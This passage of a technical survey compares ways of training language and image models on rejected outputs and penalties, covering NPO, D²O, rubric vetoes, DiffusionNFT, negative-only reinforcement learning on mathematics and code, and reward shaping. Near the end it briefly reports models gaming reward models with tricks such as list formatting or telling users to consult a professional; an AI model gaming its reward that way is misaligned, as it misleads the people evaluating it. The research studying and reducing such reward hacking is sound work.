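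Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on facts about 200 invented authors, then tested whether NPO could make it forget some of them. Plain log-probability penalties made the model produce gibberish. They proved that, in a simplified setting, a model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under such penalties, but only logarithmically under NPO. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with continued training on the remaining authors met their standard for forgetting while largely preserving the model's abilities.

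Continued training on the retained examples is positive feedback, and it also improved forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model became more like one never trained on the authors it was meant to forget. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse again. They suggest that the retained examples preserved the general form of a good answer while the penalties removed specific facts. Xu and colleagues' negative-only method for one-sided verifiers also builds on the NPO loss.

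Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, were less optimistic about dropping the preferred answer. They derived essentially the same loss from DPO and argued that it would make a model forget too much. But they also distrusted the preferred answers in safety datasets, many of which were themselves toxic. Their alternative, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), compares each rejected answer with K answers that the model has generated itself:

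−log σ( (β/K)·Σᵢ log( p(yᵢ)/q₋(yᵢ) ) − α·log( p(l)/q₊(l) ) )

Here yᵢ is one of the model's own answers, l is the rejected answer, and α and β are constants. The two reference models are q₋, which is more harmful (for example, the original model), and q₊, which is more helpful (for example, a copy from the previous round of training).

D²O requires human labels only for the rejected answers, but it also makes the model's own answers more likely, so it isn't negative-only training. Including the model's own answers stops it from collapsing. Averaging over K of these answers dilutes the effect of a single harmful one, but training would reinforce a fault that appears in most of them. To reduce this risk, Duan and colleagues added moral instructions to some of the prompts when they collected the answers.

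Using about 14,000 prompts, the method reportedly produced less harmful answers than other methods, with comparable quality. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone also reduced harm, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.6% to 33.2%.

### Rubrics with negative points and vetoes

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers can have a model grade each output against a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. A rubric can subtract points for faults. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, gives each criterion a value between −10 and 10. A rubric can also treat a fault as a veto that overrides every other criterion.

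Suppose a rubric for the question about the seasons gives 5 points for naming the tilt, 3 for explaining its effect on sunlight and 2 for ruling out distance as the cause. The sloppy answer gets 5 points, the competent one 8 and the excellent one 10. A fourth answer meets all three criteria but contains a false statement. The table shows the scores GRPO would give the four answers under three treatments of the false statement.

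| Answer | Subtract 6 points | Veto: total becomes 0 | Veto: total becomes −100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sloppy | −0.73 | −0.20 | +0.52 |
| Competent | +0.52 | +0.60 | +0.58 |
| Excellent | +1.36 | +1.13 | +0.63 |
| Excellent but with a false statement | −1.15 | −1.53 | −1.73 |

A veto prevents an answer's strengths from compensating for a fault such as a false statement. If the fault only subtracted points, an answer with enough good qualities could still score above average.

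A severe veto also shrinks the differences between the other answers, because the very low total increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With a veto worth −100, GRPO reinforces the sloppy answer almost as much as the excellent one. Once the model stops producing vetoed answers, the differences between the others matter again. A severe veto therefore makes GRPO remove the worst outputs first, without a separate training stage.

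If the veto applies to every answer in a group, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from that group. A veto that is too broad can therefore stop training on the prompts where the model does worst. A mistaken veto is also more harmful than a mistaken deduction, because no other criterion can compensate for it.

### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories that publish their methods typically combine several. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, for example, describes GRPO training with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and a separate stage of fine-tuning on answers collected by rejection sampling. The model therefore learned from both penalties and filtered answers.

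Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes checkable rewards for some tasks and rubrics for others. One rubric forbids opening an answer by complimenting the user or the question, the kind of prohibition Cheng recommends. When a final model learns from specialist models, as at Xiaomi and NVIDIA, rejected outputs can influence it indirectly.

These descriptions list the algorithms and the types of reward but rarely show the effect of the penalties alone. To isolate that effect, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the penalties and publish both results. Developers of closed models generally disclose less, often naming reinforcement learning from human feedback without giving the loss or the share of rejected examples. It is therefore unclear how much negative feedback contributes to the performance of the strongest current models.

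### Image models

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. Calculating the exact probability of a finished image is impractical, so developers can't simply apply a log-probability penalty.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, found a way to learn from rejected images without that probability. At each step, a diffusion model of the kind they used predicts a direction in which to change the noisy image. Call the old model's prediction v_old, the new model's v_new, and the direction that leads to a particular finished image v. The method generates 24 images per prompt and gives each a score r between 0 and 1, depending on how it compares with the average for that prompt. The loss is

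r·‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v₋ − v‖²

v₊ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_new

v₋ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_new

The predictions v₋ and v₊ are equally far from the old model's prediction, on opposite sides of it. Fitting v₋ to a rejected image therefore moves the new model away from that image.

In a simple case, the old model predicts 0, there are equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, and the target is +1 for accepted images and −1 for rejected ones. The loss is lowest when the new model predicts 1/β. With β at 1, the new model moves to the average accepted image, and with β at 0.5 it moves twice as far. Because the squared error has a minimum, the penalty doesn't push the model indefinitely, as a log-probability penalty does.

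Zheng and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured the results with GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps. The gain looks larger than it is because the researchers had switched off a standard technique that raises the original model's score to 0.63. An adaptation of GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps.

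Removing the part of the loss that uses rejected images made the scores collapse almost immediately. The paper notes that language models behave differently, since training them only on accepted answers works well. The experiment is strong evidence that this method needs rejected images, but an image was rejected for scoring below average for its prompt, which doesn't necessarily make it bad. Even in a group of 24 excellent images, the method would push the model away from the weaker ones.

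### Steering away from a worse model

Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique. With guidance, the model predicts the image at each step once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Guidance makes images clearer and closer to the prompt, but less varied.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replaced the prediction without a prompt with one from a deliberately worse model. If D_good is the main model's prediction and D_bad the worse model's, the system uses

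D_good + (w − 1)·(D_good − D_bad)

with w greater than 1. For example, if the main model predicts a brightness of 0.70 for a pixel, the worse model predicts 0.60 and w is 2.1, the result is 0.81. Where the two models agree, nothing changes. Where they disagree, the worse model is probably making a larger version of the main model's own mistake, so moving away from it corrects that mistake.

The worse model was smaller than the main model and had one-sixteenth as much training. Guidance with it improved FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), from 2.56 to 1.34, while ordinary classifier-free guidance reached 2.23. The worse model added 3.6% to the training compute, and nobody had to label any images as bad.

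The method works only if the two models have the same kind of flaw. To test this, Karras and colleagues damaged copies of a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of the network's units worsened FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and steering away from a copy with 10% switched off brought it back to 2.55. But when the main model had units switched off and the worse one had extra noise in its input, or the other way round, the method didn't help. The same may apply to negative examples in general, since examples of faults that a model doesn't have give it little to correct.

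*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes a way to avoid training a separate guide model. The method runs the main model twice at each step, once normally and once with some of its units randomly switched off, and steers away from the second prediction. Karras and colleagues had found that artificially damaging a model didn't produce a useful guide, so this method may not work for every model.

Like blocking, guidance of this kind leaves the model itself unchanged.

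### Fine-tuning on a few excellent images

Image developers have also had success fine-tuning models on only their best examples, without using rejected outputs. In 2023, Meta reported that it had pretrained its image model Emu on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 exceptionally attractive ones. When people compared images for visual appeal, they preferred the fine-tuned model's over the pretrained model's 82.9% of the time.

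This result is evidence against a strict rule of removing bad outputs first, at least for visual appeal. The pretrained model could apparently already produce attractive images, and a small number of positive examples was enough to make it do so consistently. The developers rejected an enormous number of images to find those 2,000, but used the rejections only for filtering. The approach depends heavily on the taste of whoever chooses the images, because the model learns their style along with the quality.

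### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Use of positives | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering and rejection sampling | Scored examples | Trains only on them | Loses useful content, and bad outputs may stay likely |
| Conditional training | Scored text | Trains on them with a "good" marker | The model can still write bad text on request |
| Unlikelihood training | Unwanted tokens | Ordinary training alongside | Penalises tokens that are harmless elsewhere |
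| DPO | Preference pairs | Preferred answer in each pair | Both answers can become less likely |
| KTO | Single labels | Usually at least half the total weight | Nearly ignores some serious errors |
| BNF | Single labels | Reinforces accepted answers | "Rejected" may mean only the worst of several good answers |
| NPO | Rejected answers | None required, but adding some helps | Fades before a common error is gone |
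| D²O | Rejected answers and the model's own | Reinforces the model's own answers | Can reinforce widespread faults |
| Rubric with a veto, used in GRPO | Criteria and a grader | Rewards above-average answers | A severe veto hides differences between the other answers |
| DiffusionNFT | Scored images | Above-average images | Pushes away from good images in a strong group |
| Steering away from a worse model | A weaker version of the model | None | Useless if the two models' flaws differ |
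| Fine-tuning on excellent images | A few thousand chosen images | Trains only on them | Copies the selectors' taste |

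## Results of penalising only wrong answers in mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming make it easier to separate the effects of rewards and penalties, because a program can mark a model's answers as right or wrong. Researchers can then train one copy of the model by only rewarding right answers and another by only penalising wrong ones.

### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

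Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics. The model answered each of 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark eight times, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers trained one copy only with rewards for right answers (positive-only training) and another only with penalties for wrong ones. They trained two more with both, one using GRPO and the other using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

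The table shows pass@k on the MATH test problems, in per cent.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Penalties with weak rewards | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

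Negative-only training, which never rewards a right answer, raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, to within a point of GRPO and PPO. Positive-only training did almost as well on a single attempt. But the positive-only model solved fewer problems than the untrained model with as few as four attempts, and scored 5.7 points lower with 256.

The negative-only model and the untrained model solved the same share of problems within 256 attempts. On this benchmark, penalties seem to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without helping it solve new ones. There was little room for improvement, since the untrained model missed only 3.1% of the problems.

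On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the negative-only model solved 16 of the 30 problems (53.3%) within 256 attempts at each, compared with 14 (46.7%) for the untrained model and 15 for GRPO. These gaps are only one or two problems. Every AIME answer is also a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that makes 256 varied guesses may get some right by luck.

Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, are better evidence that penalties can bring out an ability a model already has. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without "thinking" at length first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode. Negative-only training brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in thinking mode. GRPO did about as well, at 93.9%. Positive-only training lowered its accuracy on MATH, apparently because it reinforced the way the model already answered in non-thinking mode.

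The last row of the table shows a variant that multiplies each reward by 0.1 and leaves the penalties at full strength. It tied with PPO at one attempt, and no other method beat it at any number of attempts up to 64. It also avoided the decline that occurred after hundreds of negative-only updates. These experiments therefore support combining penalties with weak rewards more strongly than they support using penalties alone.

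In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues caution that they mainly used Qwen models, which are unusually good at reasoning, and that other models may respond differently. They also scored answers only as right or wrong, and leave open how the methods would work with graded feedback, for example on single steps of a solution or on subjective tasks.

### Scaling each penalty by the share of accepted answers

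In those experiments, the program could tell which answers were right. Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) for one-sided verifiers, whose acceptances may be wrong. NOPO samples 16 answers to each prompt and applies the NPO penalty to the rejected ones. It doesn't reward the accepted answers, but it does count them. If the verifier accepts c of the G answers in a group, NOPO multiplies each penalty in that group by

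(c / G)^γ

where γ is normally 1. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, each of the 12 rejected ones gets a quarter of the usual penalty.

If none of the 16 outputs pass, the penalties are zero, because there is no evidence that the model can produce anything better. Penalising all 16 could simply shift the model to new failures, which the next update would then penalise.

The next table shows the total penalty in a group at the start of training, in units of one full-strength penalty.

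| Accepted answers out of 16 | Plain NPO | NOPO | Penalties in GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain NPO applies its largest penalties on the prompts the model is least able to answer, while NOPO applies them on prompts the model answers correctly about half the time. GRPO's penalties follow a similar pattern to NOPO's, so both methods ignore prompts the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. The main difference between them is that GRPO also rewards accepted answers, with the same total weight as its penalties.

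To test the weighting, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and evaluated it on three other sets of programming problems. With NOPO, the model solved an average of 41.4% of them within 16 attempts, compared with 38.5% for plain NPO. With the exponent γ set to 0.5 or 2, it solved about 39.6%, so much of the gain depended on the choice of γ.

### One attempt or many

On CodeContests, the best method depends on how many attempts the model gets. The figures are pass@k percentages for Qwen3-4B. Xu and colleagues also tested the variant with weak rewards.

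| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| Penalties with weak rewards | 22.4 | 37.0 | 47.6 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 | 67.0 |

GRPO clearly did best with one attempt. NOPO barely improved on the untrained model, and on LiveCodeBench it scored slightly lower, at 25.3% against 26.0%. By eight attempts, NOPO scored higher than GRPO on both benchmarks. At 512 attempts, GRPO scored below the untrained model.

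GRPO would be the better choice for a coding assistant that shows the user one program. The results at 512 attempts matter for systems that can generate many candidates and identify a correct one, such as a theorem prover with a proof checker, and for developers who want correct solutions to hard problems as data for later training.

This use is somewhat at odds with the purpose of NOPO, which is meant for tasks without a complete verifier. CodeContests problems had about two public tests each. If several wrong programs pass those tests, a user with no other check can't tell which of the 512 candidates is correct. The extra range is most useful when a thorough check exists but takes too many resources to run throughout training.

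The increase in the range of problems solved appears real. The NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 CodeContests problems at least once in 512 attempts, compared with 122 for the untrained model. It solved 40 problems that the untrained model had not, and failed on only two that the untrained model had solved. Lucky guesses are also less of a concern than with whole-number answers, because working programs are much harder to guess. However, even the full test suites averaged only 12 tests per problem, so a few problems may be counted as solved because an incorrect program passed.

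In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the public tests. When they trained on CodeContests and tested on three other benchmarks, NOPO averaged 29.5% at 16 attempts, against 23.7% for the untrained model and 23.3% for GRPO, so memorising the training problems can't explain all the gain. Long negative-only runs can make the model's output distribution spread out uncontrollably, so Xu and colleagues monitored its entropy and kept the last checkpoint from before that happened.

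NOPO's lead over GRPO was smaller where the verifier was noisier. At 16 attempts, it led by 5.5 to 6.7 points on CodeContests, where about a fifth of accepted programs were wrong, but by only 3.0 to 3.6 points on TACO, where about two-thirds were. If NOPO helped mainly by not rewarding wrong answers, its lead should have been larger on TACO. The tasks differ in other ways, but some of NOPO's advantage probably comes from keeping answers varied, which would help even with a perfect verifier.

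Missed errors had a clearer effect. On olympiad mathematics, the models caught only about a tenth of their own wrong solutions, which left too few rejected answers to learn from. NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

### How much one wrong answer can teach

Hamdan and Yuret measured how much a single wrong answer improves accuracy, which none of the experiments above did. They used their paired models to vary the numbers of right and wrong answers separately. Between 64 and 256 examples, each additional wrong answer improved accuracy about ten times as much as each additional right one.

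Fine-tuning on 6,615 right answers to science questions raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%. Adding a second copy of the model, trained on wrong answers, raised it to 81.2%. The result was similar when the first copy was not fine-tuned, so the right answers contributed little.

Hamdan and Yuret then varied the type of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", one of the listed options. An irrelevant answer came from another science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, more than right answers alone did.

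An answer about playing the piano can't teach a model anything about compounds. Subtracting the second copy's scores may help because that copy learns which phrases are common regardless of the question, so the subtraction removes a bias towards them. Near misses added about another 11 points, which is better evidence that the model learned something from the mistakes themselves.

The second copy was trained to imitate wrong answers and was never penalised for them, so the ten-to-one figure doesn't compare the value of penalties with that of rewards. This training avoids likelihood displacement, which can make it harmful to penalise nearly correct answers in a model that writes text. The method also scored 96.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a description. But a language model wrote the wrong endings in that test, so the second copy may have learned partly to recognise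 machine-written text.

### Why old samples may call for more reward

When a model trains on old samples, there is evidence for giving right answers more weight. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied REINFORCE, a simple method that changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to

reward − baseline

If rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a baseline of 0 gives positive-only training and a baseline of 1 gives negative-only training. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update when the samples are fresh, because the effect of subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward cancels out, but it does when the samples are old.

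In a simplified setting, Arnal and colleagues proved that training with a baseline below the old model's average reward produces a new model that is at least as good and still gives a range of answers. Once the baseline reaches that average, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single answer.

In one experiment, Llama and Qwen models were trained on MATH, with new samples generated only every 250 updates and rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. When the baseline subtracted from each reward equalled the average reward for that prompt, all seven runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable.

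With this small adjustment, if half the answers to a prompt are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong one gets −0.9, instead of 1 and −1. Lowering the baseline further made the model learn more slowly, so the experiment doesn't support ignoring wrong answers.

This also does not show that right answers are more informative, because lowering the baseline adds 0.1 to the weight of every answer, including the wrong ones. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, each gets a small reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the adjustment as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that makes the model imitate an older version of itself. On this interpretation, training is stable because the model stays close to where it started.

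Arnal and colleagues found that their method learned faster than GRPO on old samples and ended up more accurate. The advantage was less clear in an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). The method averaged 48.4% across seven benchmarks and GRPO 46.4%, but GRPO did better on three of them, AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. *ASymPO* (2026) attributes instability on old samples to rewards and penalties that should offset each other but no longer do once the model differs from the one that produced the answers.

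### Old samples with fading penalties

Le Roux and colleagues also trained on old samples but got their best results by giving wrong answers most of the weight. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), rewards right answers at full strength and multiplies the penalty on a wrong answer y by

min( 1, p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is its probability under the current model and q(y) its probability under the model that generated it. A wrong answer that has become ten times less likely gets a tenth of the original penalty, so old samples can't keep pushing it down at full strength.

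On grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, training on right answers only, as in rejection sampling, was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) offers a theory that fits this stability. In this theory, the model moves towards a fixed target between refreshes of the samples, and that target is the old answers weighted by their rewards.

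TOPR worked best when right answers had 10–20% of the total weight, and accuracy fell markedly once they had more than half. Some of its advantage came from removing basic failures. In one comparison, it was the only method that substantially reduced the number of solutions that never stated a final answer in the required form.

Le Roux and colleagues also tried keeping only one right answer per problem and filling the rest of the training set with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on the grade-school problems to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a random selection. It helped less in early training on the harder MATH problems, where the model produced too few right answers to discard any.

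### How the starting model changes the result

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of positive-only and negative-only training on three starting models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, for training with both signals.

| Starting model | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
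| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised for mathematics | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general base model | Guesses answers without reasoning | Makes no steady progress and sometimes writes garbled text | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

The first two rows are consistent with the view that penalties work only if the model can already produce good alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, repeated penalties eventually shifted probability to irrelevant tokens.

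The third row shows that negative-only training can fail even with a strong starting model. The DeepSeek model was by far the best of the three at mathematics, scoring 59.4% on AIME 2024 after GRPO training, against 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math, but negative-only training damaged it.

The training set-up may explain some of this damage. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of samples, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues, so their later updates used samples from a more outdated version of the model. They also trained for 300 steps, which is long enough for the decline reported by Zhu and colleagues to appear.

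Tang and colleagues conclude that rewards sharpen reasoning the model already does well, while penalties help it discover new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that training with penalties alone produced more word sequences that hadn't appeared earlier in training. Garbled text would also raise that count, so it is better evidence that the outputs became more varied than that the model discovered new reasoning.

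Tang and colleagues' results with mixed training are more favourable to penalties. On Qwen2.5-Math, they multiplied the rewards or the penalties by factors from 0.2 to 5 and got the best results when rewards had half the strength of penalties. Zhu and colleagues' variant, which scales rewards down to a tenth, beat GRPO by 2.0 to 2.8 points on average across all three models. These figures measure single-attempt accuracy, so extra weight on penalties doesn't always lower it the way it did on CodeContests. Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, which probably inflated the scores of all the methods.

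Tang and colleagues improved results further by temporarily doubling the weight on unlikely tokens in right answers and on likely tokens in wrong ones. This beat the next-best method by 2.2 to 3.1 points. The result is consistent with the finding that penalties are safest on outputs the model often produces.

### The best balance of rewards and penalties

The recommended weights are easier to compare as a share of the total. In the variant with weak rewards, for example, each reward has a tenth of the weight of a penalty. A model that is right 75% of the time gets three times as many rewards as penalties, so rewards make up 23% of the total weight.

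| Experiment | Updates before new samples | Do penalties fade as wrong answers become unlikely? | Share of weight on right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnal and colleagues | 250 | No | 55%, if half the answers are right |
| Tang and colleagues, best setting | 16 | No | 33% |
| Zhu and colleagues, weak rewards | 4 | No | 23%, if 75% of answers are right |
| Le Roux and colleagues | One full pass through the data | Yes | 10–20% |
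| Xu and colleagues, NOPO | 4 | Yes | 0% |

Among the three methods whose penalties don't fade, the share of weight on right answers is higher when the samples are older. Le Roux and colleagues, whose penalties do fade, used old samples but gave right answers a low share. This suggests that old samples need more reward for right answers mainly when nothing else limits the penalties. Five experiments with different models and tasks can't establish this pattern, and none varied sample age, type of penalty and starting model together.

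The choice of metric explains much of the remaining disagreement. On Qwen2.5-Math, the only model both teams trained, Tang and colleagues found that negative-only training matched DAPO at 32 attempts, while Zhu and colleagues found it 1.8 points ahead of GRPO on MATH. These results are close, given how different the papers' conclusions are. At one attempt, penalties alone didn't clearly beat the best mixture of rewards and penalties in any of these experiments.

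## Whether removing the worst should come before seeking the best

Removing bad outputs first could mean first in time, first in weight or first as a condition. For the question about the seasons, first in time means penalising the wrong answer until the model rarely gives it, and only then rewarding the excellent one. First in weight means using penalties and rewards from the start, but making the penalties stronger. First as a condition means that an answer containing a false statement gets no reward, however good the rest is.

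A developer can adopt any one of these without the others. For example, a condition can apply throughout training, with no separate stage for removing bad outputs.

### What removal alone achieves

Suppose a model's outputs range evenly in quality from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), so the average is 0.5. If training removes the worst fraction c and leaves the rest in their existing proportions, then

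average quality = (1 + c) / 2

KL divergence = −ln(1 − c)

Removing the worst half raises the average to 0.75 at a KL divergence of 0.69.

The developer could instead use a judge's scores as the reward and train with a KL penalty of strength β. In the ideal case, this multiplies each output's probability by e^(s/β), where s is its score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the scores match true quality and β is 0.19, the KL divergence is again 0.69, but the average quality is 0.815. About 41% of outputs come from the top tenth, compared with 20% after removal. Only 7% come from the bottom half, so rewarding by score also eliminates most of the outputs that removal would.

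This advantage depends on the judge being right about the best outputs. The table compares removing the worst outputs with rewarding outputs by score, at the same KL divergence, for one judge who scores everything correctly and two who are reliable only on the bottom half of outputs.

| Removed | KL divergence | Removal | All scores correct | Top half in random order | Top half in reverse order |
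| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 20% | 0.22 | 0.600 | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Worst 50% | 0.69 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.631 |
| Worst 90% | 2.30 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.750 | 0.537 |

Removing the worst half of the outputs is better than trusting a judge to pick the best only if the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality within the top half is below about 0.3. For comparison, the correlation between NeurIPS reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05 among accepted papers.

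Rewarding outputs by score works better than removing only the worst fifth, even if the judge ranks the top half in reverse order, because the scores also separate mediocre outputs from good ones. Removing the worst 90% appears to work very well, provided the judge can recognise the top tenth. A judge who can only tell the better half from the worse half can't raise the average above 0.75 by removing outputs.

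A scale based on rank also does not show how bad the worst outputs are. If 5% of a medical model's answers are dangerous, removing them raises the average rank only from 0.5 to 0.525, but it may be the most valuable change the developer can make.

### The case for starting with the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make the strongest case against removing bad outputs first. They argue that reward over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in scoring the best outputs, so developers should work on those scores. In their theorem, the average true quality after training is

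∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ( β · (e^(1/β) − 1) )

where u is a score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the output that received it. The exponential gives high scores far more influence than low ones. With β at 0.19, an error at the very top counts about 190 times as much as an equally large error at the very bottom. Reversing the order of the worst half lowers the average quality only from 0.815 to 0.80, while reversing the best half lowers it to 0.63.

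The theorem assumes that quality is evenly spread, that the judge's errors only reorder the outputs, and that training reaches the ideal result. Real training often falls short, because a model can't learn to prefer excellent outputs it almost never samples.

The formula also gives a reason to remove some bad outputs first. The judge's errors matter most on outputs it scores highly, and some of those outputs may be terrible. Suppose a judge scores everything correctly except the worst 5% of outputs, which it scores as the best. At the same β, these outputs would grow to 23% of the total and average quality would be 0.63, as low as if the judge had reversed the order of the entire top half. If a separate check removed them first, training on the judge's scores could bring average quality back to 0.815 at the same total KL divergence. The check would only need to catch the bad outputs that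 the judge scores highly.

In an experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then refine it by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. The answers came either from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call "great", or from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they call "good". They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the rubric scores, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the base model.

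| Rubric | Wins, general prompts | Wins, medical prompts | Wins, finance prompts | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four varied great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this so that disagreements between a rubric writer and a judge wouldn't distort the comparison, but it means the win rates partly measure how well each model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores use criteria from experts, so they are better evidence that great answers make better rubrics.

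This doesn't show that seeking the best should come before removing the worst. The experiment compared ways of writing a rubric, and every version used both rewards and penalties. Great answers may also have helped because they contained facts the rubric writer would have missed. In one medical example, comparing answers led to a requirement to mention urgent imaging to confirm a dangerous blood clot.

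The rubrics' accuracy supports the premise that judging gets harder as answers get better. The initial rubrics picked the same answer as GPT-4.1 in 66% of pairs from the weaker Qwen model but only 40% of pairs from the stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Refinement on four pairs of great answers raised the 40% to 49%. Using more varied pairs raised it only to 48%, but the resulting model won more often, so accuracy on the better answers can't fully explain the win rate.

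The researchers left creative writing and other open-ended requests out of their hand-picked set of general prompts, so the results on that set provide little evidence about tasks where readers disagree about what is best.

### Rewards that flatten at the top

A developer who can't fix a judge's errors at the top can make them matter less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward model's score r with

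log σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of an answer that is good enough and σ is the sigmoid function from the DPO loss. Well below the reference, an extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward. Well above it, an extra point adds almost nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model does badly, which puts bad outputs first in weight.

For example, suppose one answer would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. A reader might hardly notice the difference. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

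For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". The transformed rewards gave better results than raw ones at every KL divergence they tested, with fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. The models also relied less on tricks that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. However, using the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than raw scores.

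Later work suggests that rewards should flatten for low scores too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The next table shows the reward gained from a small improvement in score, as a share of that improvement.

| Score compared with the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
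| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points below | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 points above | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO and had another model compare its answers from before and after training. After adjustment for length, the answers from after training won 0.1% of comparisons when the reward was the raw score, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid reward and 70.8% with the sigmoid reward. The log-sigmoid reward thus prevented most of the damage seen with raw scores but left the model slightly worse than before training.

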